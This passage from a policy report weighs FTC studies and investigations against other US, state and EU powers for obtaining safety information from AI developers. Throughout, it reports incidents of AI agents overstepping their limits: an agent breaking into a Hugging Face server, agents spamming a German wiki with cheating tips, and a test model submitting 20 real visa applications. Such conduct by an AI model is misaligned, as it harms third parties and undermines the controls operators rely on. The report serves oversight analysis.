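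Under the two settlements, the PBMs must stop favoring the high-priced version of a drug over an identical cheaper one on their standard lists. They must also offer plans under which patients' costs reflect the rebates, and give more information to the employers and insurers who hire them. The FTC estimated that the Express Scripts settlement would cut patients' costs by up to $7 billion over ten years. According to NCPA's *Democrats attack FTC settlements with PBMs* (2026), congressional Democrats objected that the companies had paid no fines, given up no past profits and admitted no wrongdoing.

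The first settlement came 44 months after the first study orders. That is quick enough to change how an established industry sells insulin, but an AI developer might have replaced its models several times by then.

### Social media and video streaming

In December 2020 the FTC sent identical orders to Amazon, Facebook, YouTube, Twitter, Snap, ByteDance, Discord, Reddit and WhatsApp. It asked how they collected and used personal information, targeted advertising, used algorithms and AI, and treated children and teenagers. The report came out nearly four years later, in September 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT about halfway through that period, and Twitter changed its owner and name.

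Samuel Levine, who led the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote in his preface to the FTC's *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024) that many companies had sent "limited, incomplete, or unhelpful responses" that seemed designed to avoid revealing important information. The FTC got enough material to finish the study only by threatening to take them to court.

Staff had the most trouble with a request that sounds simple, for a complete list of the kinds of data each company collected. Levine wrote that companies "often could not even identify all the data points they collected", or all the outsiders they shared them with. In a footnote to his later remark about unhelpful responses, he complained that companies had stalled on this request and given partial answers that "concealed the full scope" of the collection.

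A company that doesn't tell the FTC what data it collects may have poor records, or it may be disobeying the order by withholding what it knows. The two can look the same from outside, and a court order won't quickly improve poor records. FTC staff would have the same difficulty if they asked an AI developer for every dangerous behavior its tests had revealed, because some results will be in a database and others in one researcher's notes. Staff would need to ask first what records exist and who keeps them, so that they could distinguish missing records from withheld ones.

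Staff could still learn from what companies had not written down. Many had no written policy on how long to keep data or when to delete it. When users asked for their data to be deleted, some companies removed the identifying details and kept the rest. These answers embarrassed the companies, which would have been unlikely to volunteer them.

The section on algorithms came closer to AI safety testing than anything else in the seven studies. Staff found that companies tested their algorithms and AI systems at very different intervals and in different ways, and reported little human review. Only some had teams dedicated to AI. The FTC could see these differences because it had asked all nine companies the same questions. But staff cautioned that a finding might not apply to every company. The report mostly describes what "many" or "some" companies did, so readers can learn that testing was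 inconsistent without learning which companies' testing was a concern.

Commissioner Bedoya singled out companies' strange claim that their software could tell if a user was 13 or 14, but not if a user was under 13. American law gives children under 13 special privacy protection, so a company that identifies them takes on extra duties. "If you never look, you'll never find it," Bedoya wrote. Developers could have a similar reason not to test for a dangerous ability if finding it would oblige them to delay a release, so a regulator should ask about skipped tests as well as results.

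### What made the quick studies quick

Most of the later studies had nine or fewer recipients, so the FTC didn't need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Studies with few recipients can still be slow. The social media study, with nine, took three times as long as the generic drug study, which was planned for about 100.

The subject of the questions probably mattered more. The generic drug study dealt with lawsuits, patents and signed agreements. These have names and dates, and a company's lawyers can usually find them. The FTC had also brought cases in the area, so it knew what to look for. Its AI partnerships study, which took 12 months, had a similar advantage because it dealt mainly with the contracts behind a handful of large investments. In the social media study, by contrast, staff asked nine companies to describe almost everything they did with personal information.

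The surveillance pricing study was the fastest of the seven, but that is because the FTC published before it had finished. Surveillance pricing means using personal information, such as someone's location or browsing history, to decide what price or discount to show them. In July 2024 the agency ordered eight companies that sell or advise on pricing tools to explain how the tools worked. It published research summaries less than six months later, on January 17, 2025.

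The FTC (2025) described its summaries as provisional. Staff had drawn on documents from only six of the eight companies and warned that new information could make the summaries out of date. Some recipients disputed that their tools set individual prices. The FTC reported that the companies had at least 250 clients, but its examples of how a shop might use the tools were hypothetical because the agency had to protect trade secrets. In one example, an online shop shows a new parent more expensive baby thermometers. The summaries give much more detail on what the tools can do than on how often shops charge people different prices.

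Ferguson had voted for the study but objected to publishing it in this state. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he called the summaries "unprecedented" and accused the Democratic majority of rushing to meet a "nakedly political deadline". President Trump was due to take office three days later. The AI partnerships report came out on the same day as the summaries, so the change of government may have hurried it too.

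Staff had a better reason: the technology was changing quickly. Their comparison with scientific preprints is sensible as long as readers understand that the findings may change. Ferguson also worried that companies would cooperate less if they expected the FTC to release damaging material before they had sent all their evidence. That could happen, but withholding findings evidently doesn't guarantee cooperation, since the social media companies gave poor answers in a study with no interim report.

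For AI, the best compromise would be a short first order limited to easily checked facts about incidents. Staff could publish those findings within months while pursuing the harder questions, as long as they marked what they hadn't yet checked.

### What the FTC learned about AI partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC sent orders to three cloud companies, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, and two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The cloud companies sold the enormous computing power that developers need, and they had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC wanted to know whether these deals would harm competition.

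The FTC (2025) published a staff report on the partnerships a year later. Staff found that the cloud companies had acquired rights in return for their investments, including shares in the developers' revenue or equity and, in some cases, a say in the developers' decisions or a degree of exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. Staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to switch cloud providers and for competitors to get computing power and skilled engineers.

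This was a competition study, so it did not examine how OpenAI and Anthropic tested their models for dangerous abilities or what went wrong in those tests. It does show that the FTC can get confidential contracts from the leading developers and publish an account of them within a year. But records of safety testing are much messier than contracts, which are finished documents with an agreed text.

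One finding could still help with safety. Staff reported that the partnerships could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information about the developers that other outsiders didn't have. A regulator that doubted a developer's account of a model could therefore send some of the same questions to the developer's cloud partner and compare the answers. The partner might know when a large training run began or how much computing power it used.

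## Choosing between a study and an investigation

The FTC used Section 6(b) studies to learn about generic drugs, data brokers and AI partnerships. It responded to the AI safety incidents of 2026 by opening an investigation and sending civil investigative demands (CIDs) to OpenAI and Anthropic. An official who wants to know how developers test their models has to choose between a study and an investigation before writing questions, because the choice affects what the FTC can demand and whether anyone outside the agency will see the answers.

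### How the two powers differ

The table compares a study with a consumer protection investigation, the kind the FTC opened in 2026.

| | Section 6(b) study | Investigation using CIDs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To understand an industry or practice | To find out whether someone broke the law |
| Approval | Commissioners vote on the study | One commissioner signs, under a resolution the Commission has already passed |
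| Suspicion | None needed | A possible violation |
| What the FTC can demand | Written answers and supporting documents | Written answers, documents, physical objects and testimony |
| Publicity | The FTC usually announces the study and publishes a report | Usually private until the FTC sues or settles |
| Use in a later case | Possible | The main reason for collecting the answers |

A CID is usually easier to approve than a study. Once the Commission has passed a resolution authorizing compulsory demands on a subject, a single commissioner can sign each one. In November 2023, according to Compliance Week, the Commission approved a measure to streamline CIDs in investigations involving AI, so staff with a new suspicion about a developer may not need another vote. Commissioners vote on each new study, and a study of ten or more companies also needs clearance from the White House budget office.

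The biggest practical advantage of a CID is that FTC staff can use it to question witnesses, which a Section 6(b) order doesn't allow. Suppose staff wanted to know why the warning signs that an OpenAI team saw before the Hugging Face break-in never reached the company's leaders. In response to a 6(b) order, OpenAI's lawyers would give the company's agreed account in writing. Under a CID, staff could ask the team's members whom they told and follow up on their answers.

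CIDs can also reach recipients that a study might miss, such as nonprofits like METR. The FTC can send one to any person or organization that may hold relevant information, whether or not it suspects them of wrongdoing. According to the FTC's overview of its powers, the agency can serve a CID on a company outside the territory of every American court. That could help it get information from a foreign developer whose models Americans use, although enforcing a demand is much harder than serving it.

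Studies are better at informing everyone else. If the FTC drops an investigation, the public may never learn that there was one.

### Management questions and possible violations

In a study, the FTC can ask about anything on the broad list in Section 6(a), including a company's management and practices. It could ask every frontier developer how many people work on safety testing, who has the power to stop a release, and whether bonuses depend on launch dates. The FTC can ask about these things even if they are legal, as most of them are.

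In an investigation, the questions have to relate to a possible violation of a law the FTC enforces. For AI safety, the most likely law is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Staff don't need proof of a violation to send a civil investigative demand. The Commission doesn't need "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law until it decides to bring a case.

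A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission in it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. Suppose a developer tells customers that it tests every model for hacking skills before release, but its records show that it skipped the tests for one model. The FTC could demand the test records, the release approval and the advertisements, because the mismatch between them might be deceptive. If the developer had said nothing about testing, the FTC would have a much weaker case. Developers that publish less about their safety work therefore give the FTC fewer statements to check, which is perverse for a regulator that wants more openness.

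The FTC considers a practice unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Unfairness doesn't require a misleading statement, so it is a more natural basis than deception for investigating an AI agent that breaks into someone's computer. The owner couldn't have avoided an attack they knew nothing about. The developer might argue that testing agents makes later models safer, but it would have trouble explaining why the test had to involve a stranger's server.

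It is harder to tell whether Section 5 covers risks to people who are not customers. It protects consumers, a wider group than a developer's customers. In 2023 the FTC investigated whether ChatGPT had harmed people by making false statements about them, and those people may never have used it. Section 5 also covers foreign commerce if important conduct took place in the United States, so an American developer isn't exempt merely because the website its agent broke into was Australian.

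Other harms fit the law poorly. When OpenAI's agents filled a German programming wiki with tips on cheating, they were presumably a nuisance to the people who ran it, but a substantial injury to consumers is hard to identify. The gravest risks may fit worst of all. If a developer has an unreleased model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the whole public could be harmed, but nobody has been injured yet, so the FTC would have to argue that an injury was likely. In a study, it could ask what the developer's tests had found without having to make that argument.

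### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

In practice, an FTC investigation can still cover a great deal. On July 13, 2023, The Washington Post published a leaked, partly redacted CID to OpenAI. According to the law firm Mintz's newsletter *The FTC’s Investigation of OpenAI* (2023), the FTC asked 49 questions and requested 17 classes of documents. It was investigating whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices involving privacy, data security or "risks of harm to consumers, including reputational harm".

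Some of the questions dealt with safety testing. The FTC told OpenAI to "describe in detail the policies and procedures" it followed to assess risk and safety before releasing a new language model product (SiliconANGLE, 2023). It also asked how OpenAI retrained and refined its models, and what it had done to test whether its products could make false or disparaging statements about real people. CIO Dive reported that the FTC wanted details of the training data for every large language model since mid-2020.

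Other questions covered things that had already gone wrong. The FTC asked about a security incident in March 2023 that had exposed some users' personal data, and about attacks that used malicious prompts to manipulate a model. It asked how OpenAI handled reports that its models had made false or harmful statements about individuals. It also asked for complaints about specific "safety challenges" that the models had caused. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* links that phrase to the risks in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which range from false answers and bias to cyberattacks and the spread of unconventional weapons, a subject far from the usual work of a consumer protection agency.

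Judging by these summaries, the FTC asked mainly for OpenAI's procedures and for complaints it had received. Procedures describe what staff are supposed to do, and complaints cover only problems that the people complaining had noticed. OpenAI's answers could therefore have left out a dangerous result that only its own testers had seen, unless one of the document requests covered it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on the day of the leak in a post reproduced by Search Engine Journal. He called it "very disappointing" that the request had started with a leak, but said OpenAI was confident it followed the law and would work with the FTC.

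More than three years later, the FTC does not appear to have announced a lawsuit, a settlement or a decision to close the investigation. It is hard to infer much from this because, as ArentFox Schiff noted, many FTC investigations end without enforcement, and the agency only sometimes publishes a letter when it closes one. OpenAI may have satisfied the staff, or the staff may have moved on to other work. The public doesn't know how OpenAI described its safety testing in 2023, and without the leak it probably wouldn't know that the FTC had asked.

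The demand also drew an objection from Senator Ted Cruz. In a letter to Khan, then the FTC's chair, posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, he argued that the agency was relying on legal theories that exceeded its powers and would mean regulating constitutionally protected speech. That argument is somewhat persuasive when the alleged harm is a chatbot's false sentence, but much less so when an agent has broken into a server. A study would avoid most of this difficulty because the FTC can ask how companies test their products without a theory of who broke the law.

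### The 2026 investigation

On September 30, 2026, the New York Post reported that the FTC was investigating AI developers, and the agency confirmed it the same day. The FTC had opened the inquiry that summer to examine risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Walker reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026) that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21.

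The FTC rarely confirms an investigation this early. Its policy allows staff to confirm one if the target has already disclosed it in a press release or public filing, and the Commission can also authorize disclosure in the public interest. Neither company seems to have disclosed this investigation before September 30, so the Commission probably authorized the disclosure on public interest grounds.

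BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that a senior FTC official told Reuters the agency planned to demand information from top AI developers and from METR, and to make executives testify. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes METR as one of the organizations under investigation. METR may be under investigation, but the planned demand doesn't prove it, because the FTC can also send civil investigative demands to witnesses.

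METR would be a useful witness because FTC staff could compare its records with what the developers say. But the developers gave METR access voluntarily, and they may show outside evaluators less if they expect the government to obtain whatever they share. The FTC would do better to ask the developers first and go to METR only for what the developers can't or won't supply.

The first known CIDs went to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, at least 12 weeks after the investigation began. Each was more than 50 pages long. The 2023 letter was 20 pages, according to Michigan Public's *FTC investigating ChatGPT over potential consumer harm* (2023). Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency planned to send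 demands to third-party AI organizations later.

Even in an inquiry about AI agents breaking into computers, staff would need a company's marketing materials for a deception case, so that they could compare its public claims about safety with its internal records.

These details came from one unnamed person, and an FTC spokesperson told CBS News only that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over potential consumer protection violations. Anthropic later provided some confirmation in the prospectus for its public share offering. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors the demand covered consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security.

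OpenAI said that safety "remains a top priority" and that it would "engage constructively with the FTC". Stanciuc (2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*) found no statement from Anthropic in the first reports. In its prospectus, Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. It also warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

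On October 26, the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify. A spokesperson confirmed this to Curi (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026) and said that individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too, but didn't identify them. As of early December, these demands appear to be the latest public step. Nobody outside the investigation can yet tell whether the companies have answered fully, or whether Google, Meta or any other developer has received a request for documents.

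### Whether a study would get franker answers

A common objection to using an investigation for this purpose is that company lawyers will keep every answer short, literal and limited to exactly what FTC staff asked, because the FTC could use any sentence in a lawsuit. If the FTC asks for "security incidents", a cautious lawyer may omit a model's failed attempt to leave its test environment, while an engineer who wanted to help the FTC understand the risk would probably include it.

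OpenAI and Anthropic have particular reason to be careful in 2026, because their lawyers would expect the FTC to be unsympathetic. The week before the agency confirmed its investigation, Ferguson, who now chairs it, suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks. Walker reported that he has also accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting regulation that would block smaller competitors.

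A study is only somewhat safer for the company than an investigation, though the objection assumes it is much safer. The FTC's overview lists Section 6(b) among the agency's investigative tools and says the power "also" allows studies with no law enforcement purpose. Nothing in Section 6(b) stops the FTC from using a special report as evidence. If an answer revealed a likely violation, staff could follow up with a civil investigative demand for testimony. A developer's lawyers know this and would review the answers to a study as well.

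An official shouldn't choose a study mainly in the hope that companies will be more candid than in an investigation. The FTC sent study orders to social media companies and pharmacy benefit managers, and complained of evasive, incomplete and late answers. The same companies might have been even less forthcoming under investigation, so these examples don't show that a study makes no difference to candor.

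In an investigation, staff can also follow up on a guarded answer by questioning the person who knows the facts. ArentFox Schiff thought the 2023 safety questions were meant both to educate the FTC about a new technology and to collect material for a possible case. These purposes conflict for the company, because an explanation that helps staff understand a failure may also help them prove a violation. Testimony can't remove that conflict, but it makes it harder for the company to stand by a vague written answer.

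### When to use each route

The FTC should use civil investigative demands when a particular incident may have involved a violation of the law. The important facts are then who knew what and when, and witnesses can often explain what the documents leave out. An investigation can also force a company to change, whereas a study leads only to a report unless Congress or an enforcement agency acts on it. If the FTC finds a violation, the company may accept a binding order without admitting liability, and then faces civil penalties if it breaks the order. The order could require regular reports on safety testing, so the FTC could keep monitoring that developer.

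A study is better for finding out how the whole industry tests its models. The FTC can ask about risks to the public without first identifying an injured consumer, and it can send the same questions to developers it has no reason to suspect. It can also publish the results. OpenAI has received at least four FTC demands since 2023, two CIDs and two study orders. Only the AI partnerships study appears to have led to published findings.

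The FTC can run a study and an investigation at the same time. It studied pharmacy benefit managers while it investigated the price of insulin, and it could study safety testing while it investigates OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies would probably object to answering similar questions twice, and they might accuse the agency of using the study to get around the limits on an investigation. Staff could reduce that problem by asking about the 2026 incidents only in the CIDs and using the study to ask every developer about its testing practices and recorded failures.

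Developers not under investigation might give the most valuable answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly reported many of their own failures, and it isn't clear whether their competitors have had fewer or have just looked less carefully.

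## Other legal powers that reach AI developers

The FTC is one of several bodies that can make an AI developer answer questions. Its investigations require a possible violation of a law it enforces, and its studies usually take more than a year, so other officials may get the same facts sooner or with clearer legal authority. The table compares these bodies' powers. The last column matters because OpenAI never meant to release the model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

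| Power | Who may demand | From whom | What | How fast | Maximum penalty | Unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act survey | The President, usually through the Commerce Department | Any person or company | Reports, records, testimony | Each demand sets a deadline | $10,000 and a year in prison | Yes |
| Super Intelligence Force instruction | White House task force | All AI companies | Incident reports | Immediately | None stated | Apparently yes |
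| California SB 53 | State emergency services office | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents; risk summaries from the largest companies | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation | Yes, but only for the gravest incidents and risks |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | State financial services department | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | As in California |
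| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | State officials | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents; yearly audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Civil fines | As in California |
| EU AI Act information request | European Commission | Providers of general-purpose models | Documents and answers | Each request sets a deadline | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Disputed |
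| EU AI Act evaluation | European Commission | Providers of general-purpose models | Access to the model | Each request sets a deadline | Same as above | Disputed |
| British information notice | Ofcom | Online services and people with relevant information | Answers, documents, live tests | Each notice sets a deadline | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher | Rarely |
| Australian reporting notice | eSafety Commissioner | Online services | Reports on safety measures | Each notice sets a deadline | About A$825,000 a day in 2025 | Rarely |

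The penalties vary widely. The EU could fine a developer with yearly sales of $10 billion up to $300 million for a misleading answer, while California could fine it no more than $1 million for failing to report an incident. The Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine is trivial for a company of that size, but the Act also allows prison sentences, which an executive might take more seriously.

### The Defense Production Act

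Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to secure supplies for the military. Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records and take sworn testimony, as long as this helps to administer the Act. The Commerce Department has long used this power to send compulsory surveys to industries that supply the armed forces.

President Biden applied the Defense Production Act to AI in an executive order of October 2023. The order covered companies training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They had to describe their training plans, explain how they protected the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it), and hand over the results of their red-team tests. Because the duty applied before training began, the order reached further into unreleased models than any other American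 power has.

The administration began implementing the duty in early 2024. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the companies had committed to a set of categories for their safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. Commerce officials might therefore have been unable to compare two reports on the same danger.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. A company would first have told the department that it was training a large model or planned to within six months. The department would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to provide any clarification. This design was sensible because officials would have learned of each large training run from the company and could then have written questions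 to suit it.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have finished the rule. The duty had lasted about a year, and the government seems to have published none of what it learned. Because Biden had created the duty by executive order, Trump could end it in a day, and a future president could restore it just as quickly if Congress keeps renewing the Act.

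Critics objected that Congress wrote the Act to secure defense supplies, not to supervise software companies. This objection is weak when the questions are about a model's ability to aid cyberattacks or weapons design, or about the theft of its weights, because the military buys these models and has to defend against them. It is much stronger when the questions are about a chatbot's effect on teenagers. An official who wanted to ask about both would be safer splitting the work with the FTC.

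### The Super Intelligence Force's instruction

For most of 2026 the Trump administration relied on persuasion. On September 29 it issued an executive order on "super intelligence" and an industry accord. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits.

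Ten days later the administration took a harder line. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model under test had filed 20 visa applications on the department's website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that instead. The State Department processed none of the applications.

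On October 9 the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, responded with a statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy the harm, and that this process "is not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called it a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

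It is unclear whether the instruction has any legal force. The task force called reporting "a critical national security obligation" and referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, but it cited no statute. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", a phrase people tend to use for promises that a court wouldn't enforce. As Curi and colleagues noted, the task force also didn't make clear what would happen to a company that didn't report. Without a penalty, the instruction is closer to the letter that two members of Congress sent OpenAI than to a subpoena.

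A developer would still be unwise to ignore the instruction. The task force's leaders include Andrew Ferguson, whose FTC served demands on OpenAI and Anthropic five days after the statement, and Emil Michael, a senior official at the Pentagon, which is an important customer for several developers. The administration could also give the instruction a proper legal basis by reissuing it under the Defense Production Act, though it seems in no hurry to do so. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15. It assigned Michael to build a reporting system, and it has until about February 12, 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.

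The statement also left "incident" undefined. A day after the meeting, three federal agencies (the National Security Agency, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and the technical standards agency NIST) published a definition in a set of voluntary practices. In Hoefer's summary, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the controls its operator had put in place. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. If an attacker tricked the model into misbehaving, the event belongs in a different category. The agencies also defined a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

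This definition suits AI agents much better than the ones in current state laws. It would probably cover the agents that traded cheating tips on a German wiki, and it clearly covers the visa applications. But companies don't have to follow the practices.

### Bills before Congress

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed a bill that would impose reporting duties on AI suppliers with Pentagon contracts worth $100 million or more. The bill, described in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), would require suppliers to report who has access to their model weights, any unauthorized access or sabotage, and past cases in which models evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying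 behavior by a model.

A supplier would also have to certify at least once every 90 days that the information it had given was still accurate and complete. This would help with the problem that answers to one-off studies go out of date. A company that had learned of a failure since its last report and said nothing would also be in a difficult position.

The bill's reach depends on who sells to the Pentagon. The department left Anthropic out of the agreements it announced in May 2026, after a dispute over how the military could use its models. A developer could also avoid the duty by not taking large defense contracts. A purchasing rule is therefore a poor substitute for a law that covers every frontier developer if the aim is to learn about the whole industry.

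Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a broader bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and hand over materials such as code, training data and weights on request. Officials could then run their own tests instead of relying on a company's results. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027.

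### Three state laws

Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test. Reporting duties in the United States come mainly from state law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework. These larger developers must send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

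Those summaries are the most useful part of the law for learning about unreleased models. But a developer can choose another reasonable schedule, and a summary of "any assessment" leaves out any risks the developer didn't assess.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers the theft of model weights, or a loss of control over a model, if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category requires no injury and comes closest to the incidents of 2026. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company could argue that an agent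 looking for a shortcut on a test does not show that increase in risk.

California officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met that threshold.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. They shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of reportable events, so they will produce faster reports about the same small group of events. Illinois's yearly independent audits should provide more information, partly because an auditor can ask follow-up questions immediately. The law firm Morrison Foerster described these audits as the first that any state has required of large frontier developers. They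 won't begin until 2028.

Officials have less power to ask follow-up questions. SB 53 requires California's emergency services office to set up a way to receive incident reports, but it doesn't expressly let the office order a fuller answer. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can issue subpoenas in an investigation. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a suspicious report could justify a subpoena. New York has gone somewhat further by creating an AI office in its Department of Financial Services, an agency used to questioning banks and insurers. The office can apparently write rules, which it could use to require more detail. In all three states, though, officials would have trouble investigating a company for not reporting an event that the law didn't require it to report.

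### The EU AI Act

The European Commission has the broadest powers of any regulator in the table. Its AI Office supervises companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the technical documents these companies must keep, and any other information it needs to check whether they are obeying the law. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

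Article 92 lets the Commission test the model itself when a company's answers don't settle whether it has complied, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarizes the detailed rules, which took effect on August 10, 2026, and cover the means of access, the choice of independent experts, and the procedure that can end in a fine.

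No American regulator has a comparable power over every developer. An official who doubts a test result can repeat the test if they have access to the model, but otherwise can only ask for more documents.

Using that power takes skilled people. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported before enforcement began that fewer than a third of the office's staff worked on AI safety. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford help them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Access was slow when it depended on goodwill. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported a three-month wait, which is a long time in the life of a frontier model.

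The Commission could enforce these rules from August 2, 2026. On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), found them less simple than the title suggested. His firm represents providers in the EU, so he had seen the office's behavior before August, and he calls it "very cooperative". Providers of the riskiest models received extra questions about Article 55, which requires them to assess and reduce those risks and to report serious incidents. The requests also covered cybersecurity and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

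OpenAI and Anthropic then faced questions about their agents' break-ins. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. In a speech that October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

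In November the Commission described its questions to the two companies more fully (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These are good questions because the first would give the Commission a number to check against later disclosures, and the last concerns a problem that no company has to report as an incident.

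By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, several groups asked EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, orders to take models off the market. They also argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs the means to check those declarations. This criticism is fair, since the Commission doesn't appear to have used its power to evaluate a model in either case.

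Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the main legal doubt, which is whether the Act applies to these incidents at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, and OpenAI's was a research model, so on a plain reading the exemption protects both companies.

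The Commission has two possible answers. The first is that the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent inside another company's servers is in the real world. However, the Act uses that phrase for trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape badly. The better argument is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is what people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, according to Stanciuc. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU and must manage the risks of those models. If they use the same test environments and monitoring for released and unreleased models, a failure with an unreleased model is evidence about how well they manage the risks of the released ones.

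That argument is more convincing as a reason to ask questions than as a reason to impose a fine. To ask questions, the Commission needs only to show that the information would help it judge whether a company is managing the risks of the models it sells.

There is a similar dispute over the duty to report serious incidents. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful, because the break-in caused no death or injury, didn't disrupt critical infrastructure, and may not have infringed fundamental rights or seriously harmed property. Under the Commission's guidance, cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents, but the guidance isn't binding.

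The deadlines depend partly on voluntary commitments too. Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay". The limits of two to 15 days come from a code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. A provider that hasn't signed must show that it complies in some other way.

### Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia regulate online services, not AI models, so their powers reach a developer only through a product that the public uses.

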